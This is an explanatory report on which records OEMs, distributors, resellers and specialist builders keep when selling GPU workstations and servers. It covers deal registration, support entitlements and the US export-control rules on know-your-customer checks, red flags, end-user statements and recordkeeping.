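# Customer records kept by sellers of GPU workstations and servers

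## How GPU workstations and servers are sold, and which records a sale creates

A GPU workstation or server is a computer built around graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once and do most of the computation in training and running AI models. Nvidia designs most of the GPUs that laboratories and businesses use for AI, but those customers rarely buy the finished machine from Nvidia. They usually buy it from an original equipment manufacturer (OEM), a company such as Dell, HPE, Lenovo or Supermicro that builds and sells complete computers under its own name. Others use a specialist builder, a small firm that assembles machines to order from purchased parts, or a value-added reseller, which sells manufacturers' machines together with configuration, installation or support. All of these sellers keep quotes, orders, invoices, shipping papers and warranty files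 on their customers.

Sellers keep most of these records to get paid, deliver to the right place and decide who qualifies for free repairs. The United States, which restricts exports of powerful AI chips to China and some other countries, also requires sellers to ask buyers certain questions and keep the answers. Officials who suspect diversion, meaning that goods went to a user or country other than the declared one, can check the seller's files to learn where a machine was meant to go. Anyone verifying a future AI treaty would also have to consider small fleets bought through ordinary shops, which could add up to computing power that nobody has counted.

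According to MeriTalk SLG's *Purdue University Powers Next Generation Research With Advanced GPU Clusters*, Purdue's Gautschi cluster has 20 Dell servers with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs each, and the university added 21 four-GPU Dell machines to another cluster. Together, the 41 servers hold 244 GPUs. Purdue's purchase is public, but a buyer who wanted less attention could buy the same 41 machines from several resellers over a couple of years, and no single seller would have a reason to total them. Even one machine can matter to a government. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers* reports that Beihang University, a Chinese institution with defence ties, acquired a Supermicro workstation with four Nvidia A100s in March 2026. The evidence came from the buyers' public procurement documents, and how the machine reached Beihang remains unclear.

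### Workstations, servers and racks

A desk-side workstation holds one to four GPUs and sits in an office or laboratory. According to the *Business* section of Nvidia's 2026 annual filing, companies that want to run AI on their own premises, with their own data, are expanding the market for these machines. That market is still small by Nvidia's standards. In the year to January 2026, professional visualization, the category for workstation graphics, brought in $3.2 billion, compared with $193.7 billion for data centers (Nvidia, 2026).

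An eight-GPU server is a heavy box for a machine room, with fast links between its GPUs. Many laboratories buy smaller servers. For example, the University of Michigan's medical school requested quotes for one server with four H200s, according to a notice on Govly, a site that collects public tenders. A rack is a cabinet that can hold several ordinary servers or a single integrated system, such as Nvidia's liquid-cooled system of 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 CPUs. Universities buy racks too. Mississippi State University asked bidders to price GPU racks as line items, and CivicIQ (2026), which tracks public contracts, records an approval for the university to buy up to $9.57 million of GPU and CPU rack equipment from the reseller Software House International.

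The size of the machine affects which records a sale creates. A rack needs power, cooling and people to connect it, so somebody from the seller's side will probably see the room. A workstation can be delivered by courier without a visit from the seller.

### From Nvidia to the end user

Nvidia's accounts separate direct customers, which buy from Nvidia, from indirect customers, which buy its products through direct customers. OEMs, distributors, contract manufacturers and some cloud companies are direct customers. Businesses and public bodies that buy a server from an OEM or reseller are indirect customers. Nvidia's invoices therefore go largely to a few companies, and two direct customers made up 36% of its revenue in that year.

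The number of sales between the OEM and the end user varies. In a direct sale, the OEM's own staff sell to the end user, the organisation that will possess and use the machine, and the OEM holds all the sale records. In a two-step sale, the OEM sells to a reseller, which sells to the end user. A three-step sale adds a distributor, a wholesaler that supplies resellers and often finances them. TD SYNNEX (2025), one of the largest distributors, advertises distribution, financial services, sales support and technical help to resellers of Nvidia products. The wholesale layer can be concentrated. HPE (2026) chose Ingram Micro and TD SYNNEX for its unified global distribution, so those two firms' order files should cover much of what HPE sells through distributors.

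Most manufacturers sell through several routes at once. An edgar.tools summary of Supermicro's August 2025 filing lists a direct sales force, distributors, resellers, system integrators and OEM partners. AlphaSense's *Super Micro Computer Inc Earnings* puts the company's "enterprise and channel" revenue at $4.9 billion, a quarter of the total, in the three months to September 2026. That figure combines sales to enterprise customers with sales through intermediaries, so it doesn't show what share went through resellers.

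Nvidia's *Become a Partner* page has a category for firms that sell machines under their own brand on platforms that another manufacturer designed, so the company whose brand is on a machine may not have built its chassis. Resellers also sell Nvidia's own complete systems, the DGX line. For example, the Texas A&M University System agreed to acquire a $45 million DGX cluster through World Wide Technology, an Nvidia channel partner.

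### Bill-to, ship-to and end user

Order forms list a bill-to, the party and address that receive the invoice, and a ship-to, the party and address that receive the goods. In the simplest case, both belong to the end user and only the address details differ. East Texas A&M University's *Revised Purchase Order* (2025), for Nvidia software from a reseller, lists a post office box for billing and a numbered campus room for delivery.

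The bill-to party, the ship-to party and the end user can also be different organisations for ordinary reasons. A lender may pay for the server. Under the financing clause in Dell's *A quote for your consideration*, a direct quote for a server with four H100s, Dell invoices the finance company, which takes title, and the customer uses the machine. The ship-to address may be a reseller's workshop, where technicians install software before sending the server on, or the warehouse of a freight forwarder that arranges the next leg. A file with only the bill-to and ship-to addresses can therefore be accurate and still not identify the end user. A reporting standard from ERA (2017), the association of electronics sales representatives, separates bill-to from ship-to, and its July 2002 revision added a record for contract manufacturers and other intermediaries who are not the end customer.

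### The records in the order they arise

The table assumes a sale through a distributor and a reseller. In a direct sale the OEM holds nearly all of it.

| Record | Who holds it | Does it contain the end user's name? |
|---|---|---|
| Quote | Each seller and its own buyer | In the reseller's quote; higher up, mainly when a special price depends on it |
| Deal registration | OEM, reseller and any distributor involved | Yes, with the address of use |
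| Credit check | The seller that extends credit | Only if the end user owes that seller money |
| Tax certificate | The seller that leaves out sales tax | Yes in a university's exemption; no in a reseller's certificate |
| Purchase order | Buyer and seller at each step | Yes in the end user's own order; sometimes in the others |
| Serial numbers | OEM first, then firms that ship or repair | No |
| Packing list | Shipper and receiver | Only if goods go straight to the end user |
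| Waybill | Carrier, shipper and receiver | Only if goods go straight to the end user |
| Customs filing | Exporter or importer, its broker and the authorities | As the filer declares it; a domestic delivery needs none |
| Installation report | The firm that sent the technician | Usually, with the site |
| Support entitlement | OEM, and Nvidia for its own products | Usually, though a reseller's name can stand there |

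The Dell quote, on a Northern Arizona University website, is a fairly typical example of the first document in a sale. It has fields for a customer number, a contract, a deal ID and a billing party, and a parts list that includes even the rails and the fan, but it has no field for an end user. A customer who intends to resell must put Dell's licence and service terms into a written agreement with the end user and show Dell evidence of this on request, so Dell would learn that an end user exists if it asked for that evidence.

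Under deal registration, a reseller that has found a customer names it to the manufacturer in return for a better price and some protection from competition. Without that protection, the reseller might spend months helping a laboratory choose a server and then lose the order to a cheaper rival. Dell Technologies' *Deal Registration Program Terms and Conditions* (2025) require the end user's full company name, correctly spelled, and the physical address where the equipment will be used. A distributor that submits the form must identify both the reseller and the end user. The reseller must also describe its work on the sale, such as meetings with the customer's decision-makers, and keep dated proof. Approval normally lasts 90 days and can be extended, and any later change of product, quantity or location needs Dell's consent.

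Dell may audit all this and ask for orders, invoices and evidence of sale to the named end user. A reseller that sold to somebody else can lose the discount or its place in the programme. The scheme protects prices, though, and requires only proof of sale, so an invoice to the right customer would probably pass even if the server had since been moved elsewhere.

Many sales are never registered, since a reseller can pay the ordinary price instead. In the United States and Canada, Dell sets a minimum of $15,000 for infrastructure such as servers and $20,000 for client products, its term for PCs and workstations, so a single modest workstation does not qualify. Dell also rejects North American registrations submitted after a public body has published its tender, which presumably excludes many university purchases.

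Lenovo and Nvidia run similar registration schemes. In a training guide for Lenovo's scheme, TD SYNNEX warns resellers that Lenovo may take up to 48 hours to process a new end customer and that some countries require a VAT number. If Lenovo rejects the customer, it cancels every registration that used the customer's name. The distributor Dicker Data offers Nvidia's scheme to resellers as a way to get better pricing.

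Credit checks cover whoever owes the money. Dell Technologies' *Terms and Conditions* for partners require a reseller to maintain good credit standing with Dell, and ITPro's *Channel Focus* lists what a new reseller must provide: a sponsoring distributor, a tax or business number with proof, a website with matching email addresses and possibly a reseller's licence. A reseller could meet all these requirements without Dell knowing anything about the laboratory that buys the machine.

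Tax certificates can help show whether a buyer plans to resell equipment or use it. A US reseller gives its supplier a certificate stating that it is buying for resale, so any sales tax is due on the final sale. A public university gives the reseller an exemption instead. East Texas A&M prints its exemption at the top of the order, and it covers purchases "for the exclusive use" of the university. This wording is close to a promise about end use, although its purpose is to claim a tax exemption.

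Each step then has its own purchase order. Manufacturers try to have the end user's name passed up through these orders, and Dell's ordering site for distributors collects end-user and reseller data. Distributors also send sales reports to their suppliers, but these vary widely in how useful they are for identifying end users. Under one of the older contracts in Law Insider's *Point of Sale Reports*, the distributor reported the dealer's name, the ship-to location and the part number. In Oracle's *Submitting Point-of-Sales Data (Distributor)*, a guide for component suppliers, the "End Customer" field holds the name of the OEM, so a chip company can have that field filled in for every sale without having the name of a single end user.

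Public contracts sometimes produce more detailed records. For certain government agreements, immixGroup's *Frequently Asked Questions* tell sellers to upload the customer's quote, the government purchase order and the invoice together. By contrast, Washington State Department of Enterprise Services' *Vendor Quarterly Sales Reporting Instructions* ask sellers to report sales to each public customer in whole dollars. An official can see from these reports who the buyer was and how much they spent, but not whether they bought GPU servers or other equipment.

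Shipping produces the first records about a particular machine. The OEM assigns a serial number at the factory. The packing list gives the contents and often the serial numbers, and the waybill, the carrier's transport document, gives the sender, the receiver and the number of packages. If the shipment crosses a border, someone files a customs declaration. For a sale inside one country, the only customs declaration may date from when the manufacturer imported the machine, perhaps before it had a buyer. If the customer paid for installation, there is also an installation report. It is better evidence of the server's location than the other records because a technician was there in person, but it only shows where the server was on one day.

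The support entitlement links a serial number to a customer who may claim repairs, updates or technical help. For servers built by its OEM partners, Nvidia refers owners to the OEM for hardware support, so the OEM normally holds this record. DGX systems are the exception, because Nvidia includes three years of its own support with every initial purchase. Nvidia ties an entitlement to a company, forbids its transfer and requires customers to report a relocation, partly because next-day parts delivery needs a correct address. A customer who never needs parts has little reason to report one. For the smallest machines, this record may not exist. In the forum thread *Serial "on hold / already claimed"*, the owner of a DGX Spark, Nvidia's small desktop machine, says Nvidia support told them the machine needs no serial number registration.

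A reseller can also stand between the manufacturer and the user here, as in HPE's partner-branded support, where the reseller sells its own service contract and takes the customer's first call. A support file can also start in the wrong name. According to a reply on Dell's forum about a consumer purchase, machines sold through a retailer are first registered to the retailer, and the buyer must have the ownership transferred. For larger batches, the form in Dell's *Bulk Ownership Transfer* has fields for the new owner's address, intended use and any military association. If the contact is unknown, however, its instructions suggest entering "Accounts" and "Payable" as the first and last names, with a dummy email address and phone number.

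### One server for one university

Suppose a public university in Texas buys one eight-GPU Dell server for a biology laboratory. It orders from a local reseller, the reseller orders from a distributor, and the distributor orders from Dell. The reseller had advised the laboratory for months and had registered the deal before the university published a tender.

Nvidia sold the eight GPUs to Dell or to a manufacturer working for Dell. Its file has their serial numbers and that customer's name, and may well contain nothing more. Nvidia's accounts show that it has only a rough view of the rest of the chain. They group revenue by the location of customers' headquarters, with a warning that the end customer and shipping location may be elsewhere. Nvidia estimates that 76% of data center revenue from customers with headquarters in Taiwan was attributable to end customers in the United States and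 Europe. It can make such an estimate from information about a few very large buyers, and one biology laboratory would not show up in it. Nvidia learns the university's name if the reseller registers the deal with Nvidia too, or if the university buys Nvidia software, as East Texas A&M did in an order with 128 licences and an activation ID. Nvidia can also learn the name when the university activates a subscription for a network card. Dell's *PowerEdge* guide to Nvidia's BlueField cards tells the customer to do this by entering company details and the cards' serial numbers on an Nvidia website.

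Dell has more information because it holds the factory record of what went into the chassis, the deal registration with the laboratory's address, the distributor's order and, after delivery, the support entitlement. If the tender had come out before the deal was registered, Dell would have refused the registration and would have to rely on whatever end-user details the distributor entered in the order.

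The distributor has detailed records on the reseller, including its credit limit and payment history. It has only the university's name on a form and, if the server ships straight to campus, a delivery address. If the reseller configures the machine in its own workshop first, the distributor's shipping records show only the delivery to that workshop.

The reseller has met the people at the university who are buying the machine. It has a record of the order, the tax exemption, the room number, the name of whoever signed for the delivery and often some idea of what the laboratory plans to run. It is the smallest of the four firms, and the other three see its file only if they ask.

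The server's serial number, which Dell calls a service tag, links these files. It should appear in Dell's factory and support records, on the packing list, in the distributor's shipping record and, if the reseller copied it down, on the delivery note. Someone with the tag can start with Dell and ask each firm in turn for the matching order. Tracing a loose GPU takes longer, because its serial number must first be traced through Nvidia to Dell. Dell can then match it to a chassis only if the factory recorded the number and nobody has swapped the GPU since. The university will probably have put its own inventory tag on the server as well, and its inventory may be the only record updated when the laboratory moves to another building.

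## What United States export rules require sellers to ask and keep

If Dell and its reseller had shipped the Texas university's server abroad, they would have had to comply with the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of goods with civil and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, enforces these rules. A seller may need a licence because of the machine's chips, its destination, the buyer's parent company or the buyer's planned use. An ordinary order file usually shows the chips and destination but often omits the parent company and planned use.

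### Which machines need a licence

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Since BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect, the main threshold has been a TPP of 4,800. A chip designed or marketed for data centers can be controlled at a TPP as low as 1,600 if its performance is high enough relative to its area.

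The figures below are calculated from Nvidia's published speeds. Nvidia often advertises speeds that include sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic and doubles the stated speed. The TPP formula excludes sparsity, so the calculation uses half the advertised number in those cases.

| GPU | Usual machine | Approximate TPP | Over 4,800? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | Server | 15,800 | Yes |
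| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | Workstation | 8,000 | Yes |
| RTX 6000 Ada | Workstation | 5,800 | Yes |
| A100 | Server or older workstation | 5,000 | Yes |
| RTX PRO 5000 Blackwell | Workstation | 4,100 | No |
| GB10 | DGX Spark desktop | 2,000 | No |

A computer that contains a controlled chip is itself controlled. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirms that "advanced computing items" include such machines, so a workstation with a single RTX PRO 6000 can need a licence. The limit applies to each chip rather than to the machine's total, so a workstation with four RTX PRO 5000s is outside this control even though its total TPP is slightly higher than that of one H200.

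A card over the limit doesn't always need a licence. If Nvidia neither designed nor marketed it for data centers, the exporter may be able to use a licence exception, in some cases after notifying BIS in advance. A specialist builder selling abroad therefore has to look up the exact card. An invoice that says only "RTX workstation" is too vague for anyone to check later.

### Which destinations and which owners

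Exporters need a licence to send controlled chips and machines to countries that BIS places in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, apart from some close partners of the United States. *Trade Compliance Flash*, a note from the law firm Miller & Chevalier, describes the countries in these groups as ones that raise national security or missile technology concerns or are under a US arms embargo. China is in D:5, the embargoed group.

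On November 19, 2026, BIS added five countries where it sees a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts sales in those countries to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, if the exporter reports the sales. A seller to a Singapore office must now find out who owns it, even if the sale turns out to be exempt.

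For buyers in countries outside these groups, the licence requirement also depends on ownership. Since November 2023, an exporter has needed a licence to supply a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the company operates. If a Chinese firm's German subsidiary orders an eight-GPU server for its Munich office, the seller needs a licence even though the bill-to and ship-to addresses are both German.

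For about a year, some exporters were unsure whether this requirement still applied. BIS had moved part of it into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025, and then announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce that scheme. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, confirmed that the headquarters requirement was older than the scheme and still applied to every destination outside the United States. BIS didn't require legitimate data center operators to stop using machines they already had.

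The law firm Crowell & Moring concluded that exporters need to trace the ultimate owners of their customers, wherever those customers do business. A customer's tax number and credit record don't show whether it has a parent company in, for example, Shenzhen. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, extended the advice to resellers.

### What counts as knowledge

A seller can break some of these rules without knowing it. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) includes among them the controls on particular products and the ban on unlicensed exports to organisations on the Entity List, BIS's list of parties that need a licence to receive US goods. BIS now bases the headquarters requirement on the part of the EAR that contains the product controls, so an exporter probably can't use ignorance of the parent company as a defence.

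Other rules depend on "knowledge", which the EAR defines to include actual knowledge, reason to know, and awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness if a person disregarded what they knew or deliberately avoided learning the facts. A sales manager with good grounds to think that a customer will ship servers on to China can therefore "know" it without seeing a waybill for that shipment.

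BIS has begun to use the wider parts of this definition. In July 2025, the chip-design software company Cadence Design Systems agreed to plead guilty to a criminal charge and reached a parallel settlement with BIS, with penalties of about $140 million. Morgan Lewis describes the settlement as the first to rest on "reason to know", including awareness of a high probability.

A seller's knowledge also matters after delivery. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to sell, finance, store, forward or service an item if they know that an export violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. A manufacturer whose support staff learn that a server reached China without a licence can't simply send out a replacement part.

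The buyer's plans can also create a licence requirement. In a policy statement, BIS (2025) warned sellers about cloud companies that train AI models for customers with headquarters in China or another D:5 country. A seller that knows the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction may need a licence for the hardware, wherever the cloud company is.

Because so much depends on what a seller knows, BIS's know-your-customer (KYC) guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, tells firms not to self-blind by deliberately learning as little as possible. In BIS's example, a company instructs its sales staff to tell customers not to discuss the real end use, end user or destination. Such a policy wouldn't protect the company, and BIS would usually treat it as an aggravating factor. BIS can also attribute an employee's knowledge to the firm, so a salesperson's suspicion may count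 against an employer who never heard of it.

### Red flags and the records that answer them

A red flag is a fact about a buyer or order that should make the seller stop and ask more questions. If a seller sees none, BIS lets it accept what the customer says without checking, unless another part of the EAR requires a check. Once a red flag appears, the seller must ask about the end use, the end user and the final destination, and then reconsider everything it has learned. The seller may go ahead if the customer has a good explanation. If doubts remain, it should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, normally in a licence application.

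The general red flags include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. Others apply better to GPU servers, such as a customer who turns down routine installation, offers cash for an expensive machine that most buyers would finance, or names a freight forwarder as the final destination. A seller could spot these three by reading the quote, the payment record and the ship-to address together, but in many firms sales, accounts and the warehouse probably hold them separately.

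BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025) added 11 red flags for advanced chips and the machines that contain them. It doesn't match the red flags to particular documents, so the right-hand column lists the record most likely to help a seller resolve each one.

| Red flag | Record most likely to answer it |
|---|---|
| Customer received no exports of advanced chips before October 2022 | Seller's order history, which covers only its own sales |
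| Customer received some before October 2022 and many more afterwards | The same order history |
| Home address, no other place of use, and more chips than one person needs | Purchase order and ship-to address |
| Buyer or ship-to company has almost no online presence, or its English and other websites differ suspiciously | Saved copies of the websites |
| Installation address or location of the parent's headquarters is unknown | Deal registration for the address; company registry extract for the parent |
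| Consignee is a forwarder, bank, mail center or similar firm with no need for many chips | Waybill and customs filing |
| Address matches or resembles that of a party on a US restricted list | Dated result of a screening search on the bill-to and ship-to |
| End user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company | End-user statement, checked against a map or a visit |
| Purchaser's address is in a country that requires a licence | Bill-to address, and the licence itself |
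| Data center can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space | Data center's signed confirmation, or a site survey |
| Cloud provider can't confirm that its users have no headquarters in China | Cloud provider's signed confirmation |

Some of these warning signs are much more useful than others. Any laboratory founded since 2022 raises the first one, as does any company that began using AI after ChatGPT came out, so a seller who followed up on it every time would question many honest customers. A missing installation address is more useful, because a real laboratory knows which room its server is going into and the seller can ask for the location in one email.

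BIS also lists seven checks for new customers, especially those outside a group of mostly allied countries. The seller should look up when the customer was incorporated, who ultimately owns it, and whether its business fits the order. The seller should also warn the customer that resale to certain countries would need a licence, and get an end-user certification. For data center orders, the seller should ask for written confirmation that the end user may operate there and that the building can run the servers. BIS recommends a visit or an independent audit to confirm this.

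The seventh check concerns data centers of 10 megawatts or more, which are far larger than a small laboratory's machine room. An eight-GPU server draws about 10 kilowatts, so a 10-megawatt site could run roughly a thousand of them, not counting the power needed for cooling.

An end-user certification, or end-user statement, is a signed declaration of who will use the goods, where and for what purpose. BIS suggests separate entries for the delivery address, the installation address, the customer's headquarters and the end user's headquarters. The customer also states whether it will use the machines, hold them as stock, resell them or rent out their computing power. A customer that plans to resell them gives the next buyer's name and address. Ordinary quotes and invoices would not include most of this information.

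The person who signs the statement can lie in it. BIS suggests comparing the statement's details with one another, for example by checking whether the phone number belongs to the country where the customer claims to be. Morgan Lewis warns that boilerplate promises and signatures won't outweigh other signs of diversion. A seller would do better to seek one piece of evidence beyond the customer's written claims, such as a landlord's confirmation or a photograph of the installed rack.

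### Legal duties and advice

Neither list has the full force of law. BIS states that its general KYC guidance doesn't change or interpret the EAR, and it presents the contents of the 2025 certification as suggestions. A seller doesn't break a rule merely by not asking for a business licence. Sellers are legally required to obtain a licence where the EAR requires one, stop when they know of a violation, tell the truth in export documents, and keep records.

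BIS can still use the advice against sellers, because it publicly describes what suspicious behaviour looks like. If a seller ships a server to a virtual office and it turns up in China, BIS can cite the published warning about virtual offices and argue that the seller had reason to know it would be diverted. A small firm that has never read the guidance would struggle to rebut that argument.

### What sellers must keep, and for how long

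Under Part 762 of the EAR, parties to exports and other transactions that the regulations cover must keep records for five years. The period starts from the latest of the export, any re-export or diversion the firm knows about, or any other end of the transaction. A seller that learns in the fourth year that a server was diverted may therefore have to keep the file for five years after the diversion.

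The duty to keep records covers contracts, invitations to bid, correspondence, notes, account books, financial records and export documents such as licences and end-user statements. It also covers negotiations, but usually not an inquiry that the seller turns down. For controlled goods, the exporter must also state on the commercial invoice that they may go only to the named country and end user.

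Part 762 exempts some routine paperwork, including warranty certificates, summary quotes, sales summaries and notes on an individual customer's credit status. An exporter may therefore discard part of the commercial file described earlier, even though the credit-status notes or warranty certificates might help an investigator. It is less clear whether the exemption covers the record of a support entitlement, which resembles a warranty certificate but can also contain correspondence about a machine the firm exported.

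BIS, customs officers and other US agencies may ask to see the records, and the firm must produce them. Once an agency has asked for a record, the firm can't destroy it without that agency's written permission, even after five years. The EAR don't give foreign governments or inspectors under an international treaty the right to see the records.

Sellers don't routinely have to send these records to BIS. Apart from customs filings, licence applications and certain reports, the records stay in the seller's own files until somebody asks for them. Part 762 also doesn't require a seller to create customer records. A reseller that kept every email for five years could therefore comply fully and still be unable to tell an investigator who owns its customer.

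### Customer checks attached to licences

BIS can demand more from a seller that needs a licence. In January 2026, it replaced its policy of refusing licences to export certain advanced chips to China with case-by-case review (BIS, 2026). The change covers chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 and caps the volume for China at half of what the seller supplies to US customers.

The applicant must show that the company receiving the chips screens its own customers, so that unauthorised users can't access the chips over the internet. The applicant must also list remote users who are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. An exporter selling to a Chinese cloud company therefore needs information about that company's customers. Morgan Lewis reported a heated debate in February 2026 over whether these conditions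 were too weak or so strict that they effectively prevented sales.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the AI Diffusion Rule, already tied access to customer checks. It would have let buyers in most countries receive about 26.9 million TPP a year, or some 1,700 H100s, without an individual licence if they certified their eligibility. Larger buyers could have applied for approved status by accepting security and reporting conditions. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Morgan Lewis found, however, that the government had meanwhile imposed many of the same KYC conditions deal by deal, for instance on licences for Middle Eastern countries.

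Under the November 2026 rule, in force since November 19, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data center that will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, another D:5 country or Macau. Under the older controls, a Chinese company that couldn't buy restricted servers could rent them in a third country, because BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

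Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, counted across linked data centers. That equals about 760 H200s, or 95 eight-GPU servers. A laboratory that lends a Chinese colleague time on one server is far below that, but a small cloud company could reach it by buying from several resellers. The control also applies if a data center takes on such customers after the machines arrive, so the original end-user statement can become outdated even if no server moves.

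Under this control, BIS requires chip exporters and data centers to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. BIS only recommended the ownership check in 2025, but it is now part of compliance for these sales. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, and gives data centers that already serve the affected customers 90 days to obtain a licence.

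### Can a small seller see past its first buyer?

Tracing a parent company through several countries is difficult for a specialist builder with ten employees and no export lawyer. Corporate registries differ, owners can use nominees, and a distributor may refuse to name its customers for fear that the supplier will approach them directly. Morgan Lewis makes a similar argument for data centers, saying they are neither police nor banks and will inevitably get some of these judgments wrong. The argument is even stronger for a small builder, which may never hear from anyone but the reseller that placed the order.

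Under BIS's guidance, a seller that sees no red flag may rely on the customer's statements, so it doesn't have to investigate every buyer. The seller can ask where the parent company is, have the customer sign the answer, and require the customer to pass the same export duties on to the next buyer. A seller in doubt can call BIS. BIS accepts that some customers buy for stock, and asks only how likely they are to export the goods.

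BIS also treats failure to establish the parent's headquarters as a red flag, which weakens the reply. A small seller that asks, gets a vague answer and can't check it can't rely on the customer's word. The general guidance raises a similar problem for orders from a distributor when the final owner is uncertain, particularly for advanced computing items, because BIS expects sellers normally to have that information. In such cases a small firm's practical choice may be to refuse the order.

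BIS went further in a rule on companies partly owned by parties on the Entity List. It required sellers who knew of such an owner to find out what percentage that party owned, or to obtain a licence if the rules required one. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended that requirement until November 9, 2026, unless BIS extended the suspension.

Asking for a signature does more to protect an honest small seller than to keep its records accurate. If the customer lies convincingly and nothing looks odd, the seller has done what BIS asks, but its file contains a false name.

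### A sale that stays in the United States

The Texas university needs no export licence to buy its server from a local reseller. The licence requirement based on a buyer's headquarters applies to destinations outside the United States, so even a Chinese company's Texas subsidiary could buy the server and use it in Texas without a licence under that requirement. The recordkeeping rules in Part 762 cover exports and other transactions under the EAR, so for an ordinary domestic sale the reseller can follow its own filing policy, along with tax law.

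Several of BIS's 2025 red flags apply to a "domestic or foreign" customer, and BIS recommends that sellers seek an end-user certification from both. A Texas order for 40 servers to be delivered to a rented mailbox should therefore prompt questions even if the buyer never mentions export. But if an order looks normal, the reseller can skip the certification, deliver the server and do no further checks. If the buyer exports the server a month later, the reseller has broken no export rule, provided that it had no reason to expect the export.

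## Buying a GPU workstation from a specialist builder

Suppose a 15-person robotics company in Ohio wants a workstation with four RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell cards to train a warehouse robot's vision system. Each card is over BIS's performance limit, so sending the machine abroad could require a licence. Buying it for use in Ohio doesn't require one, and the law leaves the seller largely free to decide what to ask the buyer. One Florida builder refuses any order it expects to leave the country. A builder near Seattle has an export clause in its terms of sale, but the terms don't require the buyer to say what the machine is for.

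### The quote

The company's engineer can start on a builder's website without speaking to anyone. Exxact, a Californian builder, offers instant quotes through an online configurator and discounts for bulk orders, according to Estes's *Sales FAQ*. A customer with a complicated order can book a consultation with one of Exxact's solution architects. Estes's *Products FAQ* adds that sales staff can help customers choose between a desktop and a server, a choice that depends partly on the intended use.

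Puget Systems, a builder near Seattle, advertises machines designed around each customer's workflow and staff who answer the phone. Builders can learn a lot about how a machine will be used by talking to the customer, although they ask for technical reasons. A video editor needs different storage from a robotics engineer, and four large cards need a suitable power supply and enough cooling. A salesperson who notes "trains vision models, quiet office" has enough information to choose the fans, but hasn't recorded which organisation will use the machine or where.

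BIZON, the Florida builder, says in its terms of sale that anyone who requests or downloads a quote agrees to those terms, which include a promise to keep the products in the United States. An engineer who downloads a quote just to compare prices may not realize they have made that promise.

### Payment and fraud checks

A builder that accepts a stolen card can lose both the machine and the money, so it checks the payment before it orders parts. BIZON's *Payment Methods* page requires the billing address to match the one the card issuer has on file. The card or bank account must be American and in the purchaser's name. BIZON refuses cryptocurrency, PayPal and payments on behalf of somebody else. It can ask for more verification and cancels orders that fail it. If the order is large, or BIZON can't verify the card or address, it may ask for a bank transfer instead.

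Other builders publish simpler payment rules. Digital Tigers' *Terms and conditions of sale* require prepayment and give a 3% discount for paying by wire. BOXX, a workstation maker in Texas, sells its remanufactured machines to customers who pay by credit card or have pre-approved credit. Puget Systems' *Terms and Conditions* require approval for credit accounts.

The Ohio company should pass these checks with an ordinary business account. The seller then has good evidence that the company exists, can pay and uses a consistent address, which also helps with KYC. The seller still doesn't know whether the workstation is for the robotics team, a client or resale, and even a company with excellent credit could plan to export it.

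A seller may run extra payment checks on a large order or a foreign address without asking how the buyer will use the machine. MAINGEAR, another builder, may require first-time international customers to pay by wire before it processes the order. This protects MAINGEAR's money because a wire is harder to reverse than a card payment. MAINGEAR also refuses to ship to China, Hong Kong, Russia and several other places, citing regulatory and carrier restrictions.

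### End-user checks

An end-user check asks who will use the machine, where and for what. BIZON is stricter than the law requires. It sells only to American buyers for use in the United States, and refuses foreign entities, their subsidiaries and their agents. This excludes even a Chinese company's Texas subsidiary, which could lawfully buy the machine. BIZON's terms also allow it to ask any buyer for identification, a business registration and end-user information, but they don't show how often it does.

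Resellers must also tell BIZON that they are resellers before it accepts the order, and identify the end user and the American delivery address before the order ships. They must screen the customer against US restricted-party lists, confirm that the intended use is permitted and obtain the customer's agreement to BIZON's export policy. They must keep the customer's name, address, use and screening date for five years. If the Ohio company bought the workstation for a client but described itself as the end user, BIZON would not know there was a client to screen. BIZON's remedies for broken promises include forfeiture and damages fixed in advance, but it could use them only if it found out about the resale.

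Some sellers use a separate form, such as the *Export Compliance Certification & End-Use Statement* (2026) from xByte Technologies, a Florida reseller of Nvidia GPUs. The customer promises not to send the products to China, embargoed countries or anyone on a US restricted list, and not to use them for military purposes. The customer must also keep records of where the products go and how people use them, show these records to xByte on request and report possible violations.

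xByte's form has blanks for the customer's legal name and address, and for the signatory's name, title, signature and date. It has no blank for the actual use, installation site, model, quantity or order number, and is much less specific than BIS's suggested certification. An investigator with a signed form would need an invoice to learn what the customer bought, and the customer's records to learn where it went.

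The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) gives exporters two reasons to collect such statements. A seller can check the stated use for red flags and, if something goes wrong later, use the signed statement to show that it took care. xByte's form is better suited to showing care, because the customer rules out certain uses but does not state the intended use. The law firm also observes that exporters often skip these statements for goods under the lightest controls, which they consider low-risk.

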